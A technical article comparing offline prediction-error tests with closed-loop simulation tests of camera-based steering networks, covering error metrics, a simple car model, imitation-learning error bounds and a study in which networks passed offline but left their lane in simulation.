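# Offline Prediction Tests and Closed-Loop Simulation Tests of Driving Networks

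## What offline and closed-loop tests measure

A driving network is a program that turns camera images into commands for a car. It is a neural network, so its behaviour comes from numerical weights fitted to examples. Engineers test driving networks in two main ways. In an offline test, they run the network on recorded frames and compare its outputs with what a reference driver did on the same frames. In a closed-loop test, they connect the network to a simulated or real car, so each output moves the car, which changes the next image. Offline tests are cheap and need no car. Closed-loop tests are slow, but they show whether the car stays in its lane. The same network can do well in one kind of test and badly in the other.

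Industry practitioners are also still working out how to test such networks. Song, Nouri and colleagues (2026), in *From Research to Practice*, collected twelve questions about testing automated driving from practitioners at Volvo Cars and had five practitioners rate them. The two highest-rated questions, both at 4.40 out of 5, concerned "end-to-end" systems, in which a learned network handles every step from sensor data to driving command.

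### Networks that steer

The simplest driving networks only keep a car in its lane. The best known is DAVE-2, from the chip company NVIDIA. *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016) describes a network of about 250,000 weights that takes one image from a forward-facing camera and returns one number, the inverse of the turning radius the car should follow. Zero means straight ahead, negative values mean left turns, and positive values mean right turns. The group collected about 72 hours of human driving, paired each frame with the driver's steering at that moment, and adjusted the weights to bring the network's outputs close to the driver's steering.

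Recordings of good driving contain few examples of a car recovering from a mistake. The NVIDIA group therefore shifted and rotated images to simulate the view from a car out of position, and labeled each altered image with a steering command that would bring the car back within two seconds.

In the same year, the online school Udacity ran a public contest in which entrants had to predict a human driver's steering angle from dashboard video. Three of the entries, Autumn, Chauffeur and Komanda, have since become standard test subjects. *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2021) used all three. The contest data contain 33,808 training frames and 5,614 test frames at 20 frames per second, so the test video covers less than five minutes of driving. Unlike DAVE-2, which treats each image in isolation, these networks use a sequence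 of images. Chauffeur, for instance, predicts the angle from the previous 100 images, so testers have to feed it the frames in order.

Later networks mostly output a planned path, which a separate controller follows. Bojarski, Chen and colleagues (2020) explain in *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* that NVIDIA made this change partly because the path a steering angle produces depends on the vehicle and the road surface. According to Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025) in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, camera-based planners now generally produce waypoints, a series of points on the road ahead.

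Researchers still use steering networks, though. *PerturbationDrive* (Leonhard, Lambertenghi and Stocco, 2026) used DAVE-2 to rank image disturbances by how badly they disrupted a car's driving.

### The offline test

An offline test uses a sequence of frames, each labeled with the steering angle that a human driver or a simulator's autopilot used at that moment. The network predicts an angle for each frame, and the tester subtracts it from the label. The prediction isn't used for anything else, so if the network outputs a full left turn on frame 10, frame 11 still shows the road from where the reference driver was.

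Write θᵢ for the label on frame i, θ̂ᵢ for the network's output and n for the number of frames. The two usual summaries are the mean absolute error and the mean squared error:

MAE = (1/n) Σ |θᵢ − θ̂ᵢ|

MSE = (1/n) Σ (θᵢ − θ̂ᵢ)²

Many papers report the square root of the MSE (RMSE), which is in the same units as the angle. Squaring gives large errors more weight. A network that is 1° off on each of ten frames has an MAE of 1 and an MSE of 1. A network that is right on nine frames and 10° off on the tenth also has an MAE of 1, but its MSE is 10. Both MAE and MSE discard the direction and order of the errors.

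Ul Haq and colleagues measured the networks' mean absolute error on the Udacity test frames, using a scale where 1 stands for 25°. The error was 0.034 (about 0.9°) for Autumn, 0.039 (about 1.0°) for Komanda and 0.055 (about 1.4°) for Chauffeur.

Engineers need a threshold to judge whether such a number is a pass or a failure. Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2023), in *Model vs system level testing of autonomous driving systems*, define an offline failure as an MAE at or above a limit ε, which engineers choose from their knowledge of the task and may set differently for bends and straight roads. Ul Haq and colleagues derived their threshold from how far a car can safely drift sideways. They took about one metre as the safe distance, assumed a speed of 30 km/h and 2.7 seconds for the car to drift that far, and arrived at 2.5°, or 0.1 on the contest's scale. (A car pointing 2.5° away from the lane's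 direction drifts about one metre over the 22 metres it covers in that time.) So even this offline threshold depends on an assumption about the car's motion, namely that the error stays constant at a single speed.

Some researchers call this test "open-loop" and others call it "model-level", but the terms differ slightly in meaning. *AD²* (2026) calls a test of a complete driving system on recorded data "open-loop" and uses "model-level" only for tests of a single network inside that system.

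### The closed-loop test

A closed-loop test begins with a scenario instead of a recording. The scenario specifies the road, the weather, the car's starting position, and perhaps other traffic. The simulator renders the view from the car's camera and passes it to the network, which returns a steering angle. A vehicle model uses that angle to calculate where the car will be a fraction of a second later. The simulator then renders the view from the new position, and the cycle repeats until the scenario ends or the car fails. The test produces a record of the car's position at each step.

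The usual measure for lane keeping is the cross-track error, the sideways distance of the car from the line it should follow. If dⱼ is that distance at step j of m steps, then

maximum cross-track error = max |dⱼ|, for j = 1, …, m

One bad moment is enough to fail a drive on this measure, whereas an average over the whole route could hide it. Studies use slightly different reference lines. Ul Haq and colleagues measured from the centre of the lane, while Stocco and colleagues measured from the centre of the road because their small car drove down the middle of a track.

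Tests also differ in how far the car may stray from the lane centre before it fails. NVIDIA's 2016 simulator counted a failure when the car was more than one metre off centre. It then put the car back and counted six seconds for the imagined human intervention, so ten interventions in ten minutes gave a score of 90% autonomy. Ul Haq and colleagues also set the limit at about one metre. *Testing Between the Test Cases* (Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher, 2026) derives a limit of 0.668 m from the space on each side of a 2.164 m wide car centred in a 3.500 m wide lane. A drive that strays 0.8 m from the centre would pass under NVIDIA's limit but fail under this one.

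Lane position alone is not always enough to evaluate a driving network. A car that never starts moving has a cross-track error of zero, so studies of networks that also control the throttle need a time limit. *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems* (Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco, 2025) uses a limit of 200 seconds. Tests in traffic also measure collisions and traffic violations.

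A closed-loop drive usually cannot provide a prediction error. Suppose the road is straight and the human driver held the wheel at zero. If the network has let the car slide 60 cm to the left, the camera shows a view the human never had, and the right output is a slight turn to the right. The recorded zero is no longer a usable label, and nobody recorded another. Stocco and colleagues call the error in this setting uncomputable.

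A simulator tracks the car's exact location, so software can calculate a steering angle from any position. Lambertenghi and colleagues ran a rule-based controller alongside the network, without letting the controller steer, and recorded its commands as labels for further training. These labels depend on the controller, because a command that returns the car to the centre in two seconds differs from one that takes three, and both may keep the car on the road.

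### Misses and false alarms

Once both tests have thresholds, each combination of a network and a scenario falls into one of four cells.

| | Car drives acceptably in the closed loop | Car fails in the closed loop |
|---|---|---|
| **Prediction error below the threshold** | Agreement: both tests pass | Miss |
| **Prediction error at or above the threshold** | False alarm | Agreement: both tests fail |

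A miss is a case that passes the offline test, but the car fails in the closed loop. A false alarm is a case that fails the offline test, but the car drives acceptably. The table treats the closed-loop result as correct, though its reliability depends on the simulator's accuracy. Studies disagree about how common misses are. Ul Haq and colleagues found many, but Stocco and colleagues found few when they repeated the comparison with a different way of matching frames and labels.

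The counts in the cells depend on the thresholds. If testers tolerate a larger prediction error, some false alarms become agreements and some agreed failures become misses. If they lower the threshold for cross-track error, some cases that passed both tests become misses. The percentage of disagreement is therefore hard to interpret without knowing both thresholds.

When the offline test misses a fault, the closed-loop test can still catch it in simulation, though this takes some computing time. The fault may go undetected if the team skips the closed-loop test or runs it on too few roads. False alarms are probably harder to notice, because a team that drops a network over its offline score never finds out that it would have driven well.

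### Checks that need no labels

Labels exist only for situations a reference driver has been in. A consistency check needs no labels because it compares one network's outputs on related inputs, or several networks' outputs on the same input.

If a frame has a label, the tester compares the network's steering angle with the human driver's. If it has no label, the tester can add artificial fog and compare the network's outputs for the original and foggy versions. The road is the same in both, so the steering should hardly change. A large difference counts as a failure even though the correct angle is unknown. PerturbationDrive, a testing tool by Leonhard and colleagues, supports both comparisons. For each frame, it stores the network's commands for the original and altered images and the reference driver's recorded command.

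A consistency check works on any image that someone can alter, but a network that steers 2° too far to the left on both versions of the frame still passes. The alteration also must not change how the car should be driven. To ensure this, Leonhard and colleagues had three people judge the images and capped each disturbance just below the strength at which a person could no longer tell how to drive.

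A consistency check on stored frames is an offline test because the network's outputs do not control a vehicle. *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) reports that the effects of camera disturbances on a network's outputs were of only limited use in predicting what the vehicle then did.

### Cost, and why the offline test comes first

All the frames of an offline test exist in advance, so a processor can work through many at once. DAVE-2 has about 27 million connections, so running it on a test set the size of Udacity's takes roughly 150 billion multiplications. A graphics card can do this easily, processing a batch of frames in seconds.

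In a closed-loop test, the simulator can't generate the next frame until the network has produced an output for the current one and the car has moved. Testers can run several simulators in parallel, but each drive has to proceed in order. Ul Haq and colleagues report that each scenario took up to 20–30 minutes on a desktop computer with a strong graphics card, depending on factors such as road length and car speed. Their tests of more than 700 scenarios took around 350 hours.

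Simpler simulators are faster. In the study by Lambertenghi and colleagues, an undisturbed run took about 100 seconds in each of two simulators. But the total time grows quickly when software searches for failures automatically. The default search in PerturbationDrive runs up to 7,500 scenarios of 30 seconds each, or more than 60 hours of simulated driving.

Closed-loop tests also have a deadline for every frame. Lambertenghi and colleagues allowed 33.3 milliseconds for altering each image, and dropped one type of blur that took 95.6 milliseconds because the delay alone could have made the car fail. Testers must first connect the network to the simulator, which Stocco and colleagues describe as time-consuming and daunting.

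Offline testing normally comes first. When training ends, the team already has held-out frames, labels and an error formula, usually the one that training minimised. A poor score can reveal a badly chosen training setting or unbalanced data before the team spends time on simulation, and the test puts no car at risk. *When Autonomous Vehicle Meets V2X Cooperative Perception* (2025) describes the same order for systems that pool sensor data from several vehicles.

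NVIDIA's group, however, did not rely on this conventional order. In 2016 they reported how much of the time the network could drive without help, first in a simulator built from recorded video and then on the road, but gave no steering error on test frames. By 2020 they were running a closed-loop simulation after every pass through the training data and plotting the result beside the training error, because they considered driving performance more relevant.

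## How steering errors build up or cancel out as the car moves

Whether steering errors take a car out of its lane depends on how long they point the same way and on how the network steers once the car is out of position. Average prediction error doesn't measure either of these, and a small error can move the car further off course than a much larger one.

### A simple car model

Consider a car on a straight road at a constant speed v. The right steering angle is zero throughout, so whatever the network outputs is its error. The car turns like a bicycle: the front wheel steers, the rear wheel follows, and the distance between them is the wheelbase L. Assume also that the tyres do not slip, that the front wheel takes up the commanded angle at once, and that all angles are small. Write δ for the error in the front wheel's angle, ψ for the car's heading relative to the road, and y for its sideways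 displacement. With angles in radians,

rate of change of ψ = vδ/L

rate of change of y = vψ

The steering error turns the car, and the heading then carries it sideways. If the car starts out straight and the error stays constant, the displacement after time t is

y = v²δt²/(2L)

At 30 km/h, with a wheelbase of 2.7 m, a constant steering error of 0.61° moves the car 1 m sideways in 2.7 seconds, and an error of 2.5° moves it about 4 m. These figures, like the others from this model, are calculations rather than measurements, but they are consistent with simulator tests in which networks with prediction errors under 1° left their lane.

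A steering threshold in degrees is hard to interpret without knowing which angle it refers to. Ul Haq and colleagues based their 2.5° threshold on the same speed, time and distance, but it fits a car that travels in a straight line 2.5° off course. If the front wheels stay turned 2.5° too far, the car keeps turning and drifts four times as far. Some datasets instead record the angle of the steering wheel, which in an ordinary car turns roughly 15 times as far as the front wheels. At that ratio, a 2.5° error at the steering wheel moves the car only 27 cm.

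Speed matters too. At 60 km/h, the 0.61° error needs only 1.35 seconds to move the car one metre.

### Bias and oscillation

Now suppose the error swings between 5° left and 5° right twice a second. Its MAE is about 3.2°, five times that of the constant 0.61° error, but each swing undoes the previous one before the car has gone anywhere. For an oscillation of amplitude A and frequency f, the car moves to each side of its average path by

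v²A / (L(2πf)²)

which here is about 1.4 cm. This holds only if the heading averages out to straight ahead, as it does when the car starts straight and the oscillation starts at its peak. If the oscillation starts from zero, the car points 1.2° off on average and drifts about 18 cm every second.

Slower swings in steering error are far more dangerous because the car has time to move before the error reverses. Errors that vary randomly from frame to frame fall in between. The last row of the table assumes 20 frames per second and errors drawn independently from a bell curve.

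| Steering error | MAE | MSE (square degrees) | Sideways movement if nothing corrects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 0.61° | 0.61° | 0.4 | 1 m after 2.7 s |
| Constant 2.5° | 2.5° | 6.3 | 4 m after 2.7 s |
| 5° swings, two per second | 3.2° | 12.5 | 1.4 cm to each side |
| 5° swings, one every five seconds | 3.2° | 12.5 | 1.4 m to each side |
| Random on each frame | 3.2° | 16 | typically about 1 m after 2.7 s |

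Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, drew the same contrast. They expected errors with no pattern over time to cause slight oscillations around the reference path, and a lasting bias in one direction to lead to a crash, so they tried an offline score that adds up errors over time. The last row suggests that this contrast needs qualifying, because random steering errors leave random heading errors, which accumulate unless something corrects them.

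Rapid changes also cause problems that the model leaves out. In *Stabilizing Trajectory Outputs in End-to-End Autonomous Driving via SC-IMM Based Teacher Signals*, Kim and Kong (2026) studied a network that outputs a path for a separate controller to follow. They point out that the path can be close to the reference on average but still change abruptly between steps, which makes the controller's commands jump. They added training signals describing how path and speed should change in different situations, then tested the network on 100 short routes in the driving simulator CARLA. The driving score (the share of the route completed, multiplied by penalties for infractions) rose by 28.0%, and collisions per kilometre fell by 62.3%. The new signals were also based on information about hazards, so smoother output may not explain the whole gain.

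### Steering back towards the centre

The errors in the table do not depend on where the car is. A real network's errors do, because the camera image changes as the car drifts. Suppose a network has a constant bias b to one side and also steers back by k degrees for every metre of displacement. Its steering angle is then

δ = b − ky

The car settles at the offset y = b/k, where the bias and the correction cancel. With a bias of 0.5°, a network with k = 1 settles 0.5 m from the centre. A network with k = 0.25 settles 2 m away, outside the one-metre limit that NVIDIA and Ul Haq et al. both used. But on frames recorded from the lane centre, y is zero and both networks output 0.5°, so no error formula can distinguish them on those frames.

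The car settles only if the network also corrects the car's heading. If the network responds to displacement alone, the car reaches the offset b/k while still pointing outwards, overshoots to 2b/k, and then swings back and forth indefinitely. With k = 1 and just enough heading correction to prevent overshoot, the random errors from the table typically displace the car by roughly 0.4 m, however long the drive lasts. Both parts of the contrast Codevilla and colleagues drew therefore depend on how the network steers back. With enough correction, random errors cause only limited displacement and a bias causes only an offset.

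A network can also respond to displacement by steering the wrong way. For example, a network with no bias might steer 0.25° further away from the lane centre for every metre of displacement and ignore the car's heading. Its prediction error on frames from the lane centre would be zero. In the model, a gust that pushes the car 1 cm sideways leads to a displacement of 1 m after about 16 seconds and 4 m after about 20. The displacement roughly doubles every two seconds.

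Human drivers wander a little, so real recordings contain a faint trace of k. At 10 cm from the centre, the correction is 0.1° for k = 1 and 0.025° for k = 0.25, a difference that is small compared with a bias of 0.5°. Codevilla and colleagues concluded that validation data should include recoveries from disturbances, which side cameras can help provide. NVIDIA's group used shifted and rotated images to supply similar examples for training DAVE-2.

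### Mistakes that change the next input

The car model is a special case of a problem studied in imitation learning, where a program learns a task from recordings of an expert doing it. Researchers call the program a policy and each situation it faces a state. When a policy trained only on the expert's states acts for itself, its actions may lead it into quite different ones. This change is called a distribution shift.

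Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed how costly this can be. Let ε be the probability that the policy chooses a different action from the expert, averaged over the states the expert visits. Let each step of the task cost between 0 and 1, and let the task last T steps. Then

policy's total cost ≤ expert's total cost + T²ε

The chance of at least one mistake over the whole task is at most Tε. After a mistake, the policy may be somewhere unfamiliar and incur the maximum loss on every remaining step, of which there are at most T. Multiplying these two bounds gives T²ε.

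A 50-second drive at 20 frames per second has 1,000 steps. If a policy disagrees with the expert on one frame in 10,000, the expected number of mistakes in an offline test of that length is 0.1. In the closed loop, the theorem allows an expected extra cost of up to 100, equivalent to 100 steps of complete failure. The cost gets this high if every mistake happens early in the drive and leaves the car stuck in a ditch until the end. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites examples in which the extra cost grows this fast, so nobody can improve the bound without further assumptions.

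The theorem's error rate, ε, counts disagreements with the driver regardless of their size. This suits a policy that chooses between left, straight and right. But a network that outputs a steering angle almost never matches the driver's angle exactly, so its ε is close to 1 and the bound is useless. An MAE of 1° cannot be substituted for ε.

The mechanism is as relevant to recent systems as to those of 2010. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, a 2026 survey by Guan, Liu and colleagues, describes how a policy that departs from expert behaviour enters states that are rare in its training data, where further errors take it off its route or into a collision.

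### Collecting labels where the learner goes

Ross and colleagues also proved a bound for errors on the states that the policy itself reaches. Let ε now be the rate of disagreement on those states. Let u be the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Then

policy's total cost ≤ expert's total cost + uTε

Again the cost of each step lies between 0 and 1. If the expert can recover from any wrong action within a few steps, u is small and the extra cost grows only in proportion to T. If there is a wrong action the expert cannot recover from, u may be as large as T, and the bound is no better than the earlier one.

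The group proposed an algorithm called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, to get a low error rate on those states. It begins with ordinary training on the expert's recordings. The trained policy then drives, and the expert, who need not be in control, supplies the right action for every state the policy reaches. The algorithm adds these labels to the earlier data, trains a new policy on all of it, and repeats.

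DAgger was tested on Super Tux Kart, a racing game, using a track that floats in space so that the kart can fall off. A human supplied the steering labels. The policy was a linear function of a 25 × 19 pixel image and updated the steering five times a second. When the policy trained only on human laps, extra laps did not reduce falls, because the laps were much alike and contained little about how to recover. With DAgger, which added about one lap of data per round, the kart almost never fell after five rounds and never fell after 15. An earlier method by Ross and Bagnell still produced about two falls per lap after 20 rounds.

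DAgger's theoretical guarantee assumes unlimited data in each round, a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, and a training loss that is strongly convex, meaning bowl-shaped with a single lowest point. The loss must also be at least as large as the rate of disagreement. Under these conditions, at least one of the trained policies has an extra cost of at most uTε plus a constant, where ε is the lowest average loss that any one policy could achieve on all the states collected. Deep networks generally don't meet the convexity condition, so the case for using DAgger with them rests more on experiments.

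The second bound means that prediction error can be informative for testing if the frames come from the network's own driving. But collecting those frames requires a closed loop, and a person or a program has to label them. Lambertenghi and colleagues used a rule-based controller to label them in simulation. On a recording of a human driver, a tester can measure only the first kind of error.

### When the length of the drive stops mattering

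In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed that whether learning from recordings alone is worse than methods like DAgger depends on how the policy learns. For years, researchers had taken the factor T² as a sign that it was inherently worse. The paper studied the logarithmic loss, where the policy assigns a probability to each possible action and the loss is log(1/p), with p the probability it gave the expert's action.

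Their main result requires the expert always to act the same way in the same state, and the set of candidate policies to include the expert's. If the total reward for the task lies between 0 and R, and the learner has n complete expert recordings, then with probability at least 1 − η

expert's reward − policy's reward ≤ 8R log(2N/η)/n

where N is the number of candidate policies. T does not appear. If the policy uses the same parameters at every step, as driving networks do, N need not grow with T either. With separate parameters for each step, log N grows in proportion to T and the penalty for long tasks returns.

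The proof compares whole drives instead of single frames. The policy and the expert pass through the same states until they first disagree, so the chance that they disagree at some point in a drive is the same whichever of them is driving. Expert recordings are therefore enough to estimate that chance. The loss of reward is at most R times that chance, however many steps follow the first disagreement.

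If every step earns its own reward of up to 1, R can be as large as T, and the shortfall can grow in proportion to T. Foster and colleagues proved that no method can do better in general in this case, even if it can consult the expert during training. If the expert acts partly at random, the shortfall shrinks more slowly as recordings are added, and the number of recordings needed may grow with T².

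This is consistent with Ross and Bagnell's inequality, which starts from a given error rate per step, whereas Foster and colleagues bound how many recordings a particular way of training needs. If a tester knows only that a finished policy errs on one frame in 10,000, the T² worst case still applies, because the errors might be spread across many drives. Knowing what share of complete drives contain any error would be more useful.

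In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the shortfall did not grow with the length of the task when rewards were scaled to remove the effect of length. Driving may be less favourable because a human driver reacts to things outside the camera's view and does not steer identically each time, so the candidate policies probably do not include the driver's. Foster and colleagues give some guarantees for that case but leave a thorough study to others.

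### Exponential growth with continuous actions

Another difficulty is that a network can come close to the expert's steering angle without ever matching it exactly. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives a simple example in which a learner estimates a curve from n exact samples. Its average error can fall to about 1/n, but the probability that it returns exactly the right value at a new point stays at zero. The bounds of Ross and Bagnell and of Foster and colleagues both rely on learning to match the expert's actions exactly. Rounding the angles to a limited set of values makes exact matches possible, but the rounding error can grow as the task proceeds.

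Simchowitz and colleagues therefore measured offline error as the size of the difference between the policy's action and the expert's in the expert's states, summed over the steps. This is much closer to the MSE and MAE used in offline tests of driving networks. Closed-loop error was the policy's extra cost when it controlled the system. The cost was bounded and could not jump when the state or action changed slightly. The learner had only the expert's recordings and did not know exactly how the system responded to actions.

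Their first theorem concerns systems that look harmless. The expert and the system are smooth and free of randomness, and the effect of any disturbance dies away exponentially, both under the expert's control and with no control at all. The policy must also be smooth, without memory, and with no randomness except noise that is the same in every state. For any method of producing such policies, there is a system where the closed-loop error is at least a constant times

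1.05^T × ε

up to a fixed ceiling, although a suitable method can keep the offline error below a constant times ε. Over 100 steps, 1.05^T is about 130.

The proof relies on pairs of systems that look the same in the expert's recordings. Each has an expert that keeps it steady, but either expert's policy would destabilise the other system. In the simplest version, the state is one number x, and at each step the system multiplies it by either +1.2 or −1.2 (any number above 1 would do) and adds the policy's action. If the action is c times x, the multiplier becomes c + 1.2 or c − 1.2. For any c, at least one of these is 1.2 or more in size, so a small initial error keeps growing in one of the two systems. This one-number version is not stable without control, so the full proof uses a more elaborate pair. The network that steered away from the centre failed in a similar way, because its behaviour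 on the expert's states did not show how it would respond slightly outside them.

If the system may be unstable without control but the expert still keeps it stable, the growth factor becomes 2^T, again up to a ceiling. This result applies to every method that learns from recordings alone, including those that produce policies with memory or arbitrary randomness. The theorem also requires the state's dimension to grow with the logarithm of T.

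Simchowitz and colleagues tested learned policies on the stable system from their first proof. As an ordinary network trained, its error on held-out expert data fell, but its closed-loop performance got worse. Random actions did better than every learned policy tested, because the system returns to rest on its own unless bad steering prevents it.

These theorems show that bad cases exist, but driving a car on a road need not be one of them. Neither result fits the model car exactly. When its wheels are straight, a heading error stays constant and the displacement grows at a steady rate. Engineers also know which way a given steering input turns a car. But the limit on what a small average error on the expert's states can guarantee still applies to driving.

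The same paper gives two conditions that each guarantee a limit on closed-loop error. The first is that the policy itself keeps the system stable, so that small disturbances die away while it is in control. The closed-loop error is then at most a constant times the offline error, regardless of T. This corresponds to the car with a positive k and enough heading correction. The second is that the expert's recorded states are spread out smoothly instead of lying along a narrow path. If the expert also stabilises the system, both policies are smooth and the offline error is already small, the closed-loop error grows only in proportion to T, apart from a term for the thinly covered edges of the data.

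### Ways to prevent the growth

Engineers can limit the build-up of errors by changing how a policy acts or what data it learns from. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) analysed one method of each kind in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*. In action chunking, the policy selects several actions at once and carries them all out before using new observations. If the system is stable without control and the chunks are long enough, the total squared deviation from the expert's path is at most a constant times the squared prediction error on the expert's states. Each chunk gives earlier disturbances time to die away before the policy can react badly to them.

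*Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) disputes part of this explanation. For smooth systems without randomness, it shows that chunks of m steps lower the bound on error growth over T steps from 2^T to (m + 1)^(T/m). A policy that acts on old observations, without chunking, achieves the same reduction, so the benefit may come from reacting less directly to the latest state. Reacting less directly is a doubtful remedy for a car, because a car that has started to turn does not straighten up by itself.

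The controller between a network and the wheels also affects how errors grow. *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control* (2026) treats the strength of the controller's response as one factor in that growth. Two cars with the same path-predicting network, and so the same prediction error, could drift by different amounts if their controllers' responses differ in strength.

The second method that Zhang and colleagues analysed does not require a system that is stable without control. While the expert demonstrates the task, a computer adds small random disturbances to the actions before the system carries them out. It records the expert's intended actions as the labels and leaves some demonstrations undisturbed. The disturbances push the system mostly in the directions where errors would grow, so the recordings show how the expert corrects those errors. The analysis assumes that the system is smooth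 and that the expert keeps it stable. Unlike DAgger, the method needs only one round of data collection, and the expert never has to label the learner's mistakes.

For a car, such recordings would contain frames from both sides of the lane centre, each labelled with the driver's correction. An offline test on them could distinguish the network with k = 1 from the one with k = 0.25 if the disturbances were large enough for the difference to stand out from the bias.

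## Steering networks that passed offline and left their lane in simulation

In theory, a network with small prediction errors can still steer a car out of its lane. To measure how often this happens, Ul Haq and colleagues put three steering networks through an offline test and a closed-loop test in the same simulated scenarios. In about two thirds of the drives where a network failed the closed-loop test, it had passed the offline test.

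### Networks and scenarios

The networks were Autumn, Chauffeur and Komanda, all entries in a Udacity contest. Autumn computes how parts of the picture have moved between frames and passes the result to a convolutional network, the usual type for images. Chauffeur and Komanda add a recurrent part, which carries over information from earlier frames. Autumn and Chauffeur use a cropped image, while Komanda uses the full image.

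The other public networks the group found were much less accurate or did not work with their simulator. Their copy of Chauffeur was less accurate than the original, with an RMSE of 0.092 on the Udacity test frames compared with the 0.058 Udacity had reported. The group attributed the difference to software versions.

The simulator was PreScan, a commercial product that carmakers use widely. The group described each scenario with 32 attributes of the road, the car, the weather and the surroundings. Road types included straight, curved and crossing, and the weather could be sunny, rainy or snowy. Constraints ruled out unrealistic combinations, such as driving faster than 20 km/h on a steep curved road.

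These attributes allow more than four billion combinations, far too many to simulate. The group therefore used pairwise coverage, in which every permitted pair of values for any two attributes appears in at least one scenario. This took only 90 scenarios. Rare conditions such as extreme snow come up far more often in them than in ordinary driving, so the study's failure rates are not estimates for everyday roads.

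In the offline test, the simulator moved the car along a path calculated from the road's shape, rendered the camera's view, and labelled each frame with a steering angle derived from the path. The labels were therefore smoother than a human driver's steering. In the closed-loop test, the network steered the car through the same scenario from the start. Both tests used the same simulator and road, so image quality cannot explain the difference in their results.

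But networks trained on real video might do badly in both tests just because simulated images look different. To check this, the group generated 100 sunny scenarios resembling the Udacity test video. For 92 of them, they found a stretch of the real video with similar steering and compared each network's MAE on the pair. The average difference was 0.7° for Autumn, 0.6° for Komanda and 2.0° for Chauffeur.

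The group concluded that simulated frames are a reliable substitute for real ones. This is doubtful for Chauffeur. Its MAE on the whole real test video was only 1.4°, but in about a third of its pairs the errors on real and simulated frames differed by more than 2.5°, and the error was always larger on the simulated frames. The check also did not cover the rain, snow and fog used in the main experiment.

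### The two thresholds

The exact closed-loop limit was 1.05 m. The group capped distances at 1.5 m, divided them by 1.5 to get a score between 0 and 1, and set the limit at 0.7. Below, "unsafe" describes drives at or over this limit.

A network passed the offline test in a scenario if its MAE was below 2.5°, which the group had matched to a one-metre drift in 2.7 seconds at 30 km/h. They chose the slowest speed on their normal roads and took the time from research on how quickly drivers brake. The car covers 22.5 m in that time, and

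22.5 m × tan 2.5° ≈ 0.98 m

The offline limit treats a steering error as a heading error. In the simple car model, a constant steering error of 0.61° is enough to move the car 1 m in that time, so by that standard the limit is about four times too lenient, and more so at higher speeds. None of the three networks would meet a limit of 0.61°, even on the Udacity video.

The comparison with the car model assumes that the contest's angles are those of the front wheels. The group followed earlier work in treating a value of 1 as 25°, but found no explicit statement of the unit.

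A lenient offline limit produces more misses, so part of the disagreement may come from the threshold. The group reports that halving the limit to 1.25° changes the counts, but the two tests still disagree in many scenarios, and the offline results are still more optimistic.

### How often the tests disagreed

The tables show the results for the 90 scenarios.

| Autumn | Safe drive | Unsafe drive | Total |
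|---|---|---|---|
| **MAE below 2.5°** | 13 | 40 | 53 |
| **MAE of 2.5° or more** | 1 | 36 | 37 |
| **Total** | 14 | 76 | 90 |

| Chauffeur | Safe drive | Unsafe drive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **MAE below 2.5°** | 18 | 57 | 75 |
| **MAE of 2.5° or more** | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| **Total** | 18 | 72 | 90 |

| Komanda | Safe drive | Unsafe drive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **MAE below 2.5°** | 13 | 53 | 66 |
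| **MAE of 2.5° or more** | 1 | 23 | 24 |
| **Total** | 14 | 76 | 90 |

The offline and simulation tests disagreed in 41 scenarios for Autumn (46%), 57 for Chauffeur (63%) and 54 for Komanda (60%). In nearly all of these, the network passed offline but drove unsafely in simulation. Such cases made up 40 of Autumn's 76 unsafe drives (53%), 57 of Chauffeur's 72 (79%) and 53 of Komanda's 76 (70%).

These percentages depend heavily on the choice of scenarios. *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (2019), an earlier and smaller version of the study by the same group, used 50 scenarios and did not include Komanda. The tests disagreed in 44% of those scenarios for Autumn, close to the later figure, but in only 34% for Chauffeur, about half the later figure. None of the disagreements were false alarms.

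The group also calculated Spearman's rank correlation, which measures agreement without thresholds. It is 1 if the scenarios with larger prediction errors are always the ones where the car strays further, and 0 if the two rankings are unrelated. Ul Haq (2022), in *Scalable and Practical Automated Testing of Deep Learning Models and Systems*, reports correlations of 0.397 for Autumn, 0.369 for Chauffeur and 0.455 for Komanda. The 1.5 m cap may have affected these values, because under it a car that strays 1.6 m counts the same as one that leaves the road.

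Prediction error gave some indication of how far the car would stray, but far too little to replace the simulation. At one point the 2021 article states that prediction errors "are not correlated with unsafe deviations", but its own figures don't support this, because correlations of about 0.4 across 90 scenarios are very unlikely to arise by chance.

### A car that drifted with errors below 1°

In one case the group describes, the scenario produced a little over 60 frames, and the network's prediction error was below 1° on every frame. When the same network steered, the car strayed more than 1.5 m from the lane centre. The network would still have passed the offline test if the threshold had been tightened to 1°, or if the test had used the worst frame instead of the average.

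The group attributes the lane departures to small errors that accumulated over time. This is plausible, because in the car model a constant steering error of 1° at 30 km/h moves the car 1.5 m sideways in about 2.6 seconds. But the errors would have had to stay close to 1° and in the same direction throughout, and the published error plot shows only their size, not their direction.

The offline test measured the network's errors only on the simulator's path. A second possible explanation is that the errors became much larger once the car had drifted, say, half a metre and the network was receiving different images. The example doesn't show which explanation is right, and both may be, but they call for different repairs to the offline test. If small errors simply added up, a score that keeps their direction and order might detect the problem on the same frames. If the network steered badly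 once the car was out of position, the tester would need frames from those positions.

### Why false alarms were so rare

Only two of the 270 results were false alarms, and both were close to the limits. In one scenario, Autumn had an MAE of 2.6° and the car strayed 1.00 m. In another, Komanda had an MAE of 2.7° and the car strayed 1.04 m, a centimetre inside the limit. The group examined both drives and judged that the cars would have strayed further if the roads had been longer.

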